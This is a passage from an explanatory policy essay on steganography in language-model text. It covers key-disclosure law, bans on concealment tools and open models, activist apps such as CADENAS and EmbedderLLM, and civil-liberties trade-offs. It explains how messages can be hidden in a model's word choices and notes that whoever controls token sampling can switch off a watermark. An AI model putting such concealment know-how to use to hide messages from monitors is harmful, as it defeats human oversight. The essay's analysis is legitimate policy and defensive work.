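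An innocent person can't hand over a key that never existed. Under British law, if she presents enough evidence to raise a doubt about whether she had the key, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she did. For stego text, the rules should protect her earlier. Police should have evidence from outside the text, such as matching software on the suspect's device or an accomplice's testimony, before they demand a key.

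The power to demand a suspect's key is separate from the power to demand help from companies. *An LLM Framework For Cryptography Over Chat Channels* (Gligoroski, Raikwar and Jha, 2025) mentions Britain's demand that Apple build a way into users' encrypted data. Such access might give police the texts on a suspect's account, but they would still need the steganographic key to read anything hidden in those texts.

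### Banning tools or restricting open models

A ban on software that can hide messages would be difficult to write because it would also cover software with legitimate uses. Arithmetic coding, the basis of several schemes, is also a standard way to compress files. Mächtle and colleagues' seed channel needs only an ordinary program for running models. Hugging Face's watermarking software could help one person send another a private signal, but it can also help a company comply with Article 50.

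A narrower ban could cover only software made specifically to conceal messages. It would remove such apps from the main app stores and make them riskier to own. But Moscow's agents used a program that was never on sale. The ban would most affect people who depend on an app that somebody else maintains, and these are more likely to be activists than spies.

A ban can work better when it targets a specific harmful purpose, as the marking rules show. Signatories of the EU code promise not to market tools meant to circumvent marks, and China forbids tools for maliciously removing labels. These rules don't affect most private steganography. Laws against stealing trade secrets or passing information to a foreign service apply however the offender sent the message, so they don't need to define hidden text.

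Restricting open-weight models would have even less effect on this threat. Governments can't recall copies people have already downloaded, and even a model as old as GPT-2 can hide a short message. Requiring developers to build in a watermark wouldn't solve the problem either, because anyone who controls the software that picks each token can switch off a watermark added at that step. There may be good reasons to restrict some open models, but the risk of hidden messages in text adds little to them.

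### Tools for activists and journalists

Some people build these tools to protect users from governments. CADENAS is an Android app that the research company Galois developed with the University of Florida. Galois' *Subverting Censorship* describes it as a prototype for pro-democracy activists and suggests that journalists and whistleblowers could use it too. The user types a message such as "Meet at dawn", and the app encrypts it and hides it in a language model's word choices, much like the schemes described earlier.

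Because the message is hidden in the words, the user could print the text on a poster or copy it out by hand. A paper copy would avoid online monitoring, though a copying mistake could make the hidden message unreadable.

Galois reports that the app's text appears indistinguishable from ordinary GPT output. The developers want it to eventually pass for human writing, which is much harder and matters more to activists who have always written their own posts. If police at a checkpoint found the app on an activist's phone, that could also give her away.

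Gligoroski and colleagues designed EmbedderLLM for a future in which governments monitor or ban ordinary encryption. It has a language model write a text that contains the characters of an encrypted message at particular positions. The recipient reads those characters and decrypts them, so the sender and recipient can use different models. This avoids one of the main practical problems with schemes that require both sides to run exactly matching software.

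The proposal also includes a way for two people to agree on a secret key in an open chat. Each sends the other a public key hidden in a message. A typical public key of this kind has 256 bits, which would take 43 characters from a 64-character alphabet, at six bits per character. Because the two people don't yet share a secret, they can't use one to choose where to hide the characters, so a warden who knows the method can look in the same places.

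The letters a warden sees at the chosen positions depend on how the scheme encodes the key. If it used all 26 letters equally often, "z" would appear at those positions about 4% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% in normal English, and the warden could notice this over several messages. Gligoroski and colleagues maintain that their texts are indistinguishable from human-like chat, but a defender should check the letters at the chosen positions as well as how natural the whole text sounds.

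The same app can serve a dissident and a spy, and nothing in the software distinguishes the two. A use may also be legal in one country and illegal in another. An American company can lawfully develop an app for journalists whose government would imprison them for using it. A democratic government that banned the app at home would make it harder for developers to maintain it for people abroad.

### The arguments over security and privacy

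Supporters of tighter controls can point out that a hidden channel doesn't need many users to do great harm. One agent in a weapons laboratory could send an encryption key or the date of an operation in a few ordinary posts. If an app like CADENAS became popular, its innocent users would also make that agent harder to identify. Finding message-hiding software on a suspect's phone is a strong clue today, but it would be a much weaker one if a million people had the software.

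That loss would be real, but a ban wouldn't stop an intelligence service from writing its own program, and the FBI caught the Russian agents without such a ban. Investigators could use the same court-approved searches and long surveillance on someone who hides messages in AI text. Because the clue on the phone would be weaker, they would need more evidence about the suspect's contacts and behaviour, which would make some investigations slower and more expensive.

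Civil liberties groups also have a serious concern about enforcement. Text that hides a message well looks like normal text, so a government that searches for it in everyone's messages has to treat normal writing as suspicious. If that government can also force people to hand over keys, it could imprison someone for failing to decrypt a letter that contains no secret. A government that already punishes dissent would have a strong reason to use this power broadly.

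These dangers come mainly from searching everyone and from demanding keys on weak evidence. They do not justify preventing a court from approving a search of one person who has access to stolen files and unexplained contact with a foreign service. Courts can limit the search to relevant devices and require an independent examiner to repeat any decoding. They should not allow a demand for a key based only on a detector's alert, because on a large platform nearly everyone who received such a demand would have no key to give.
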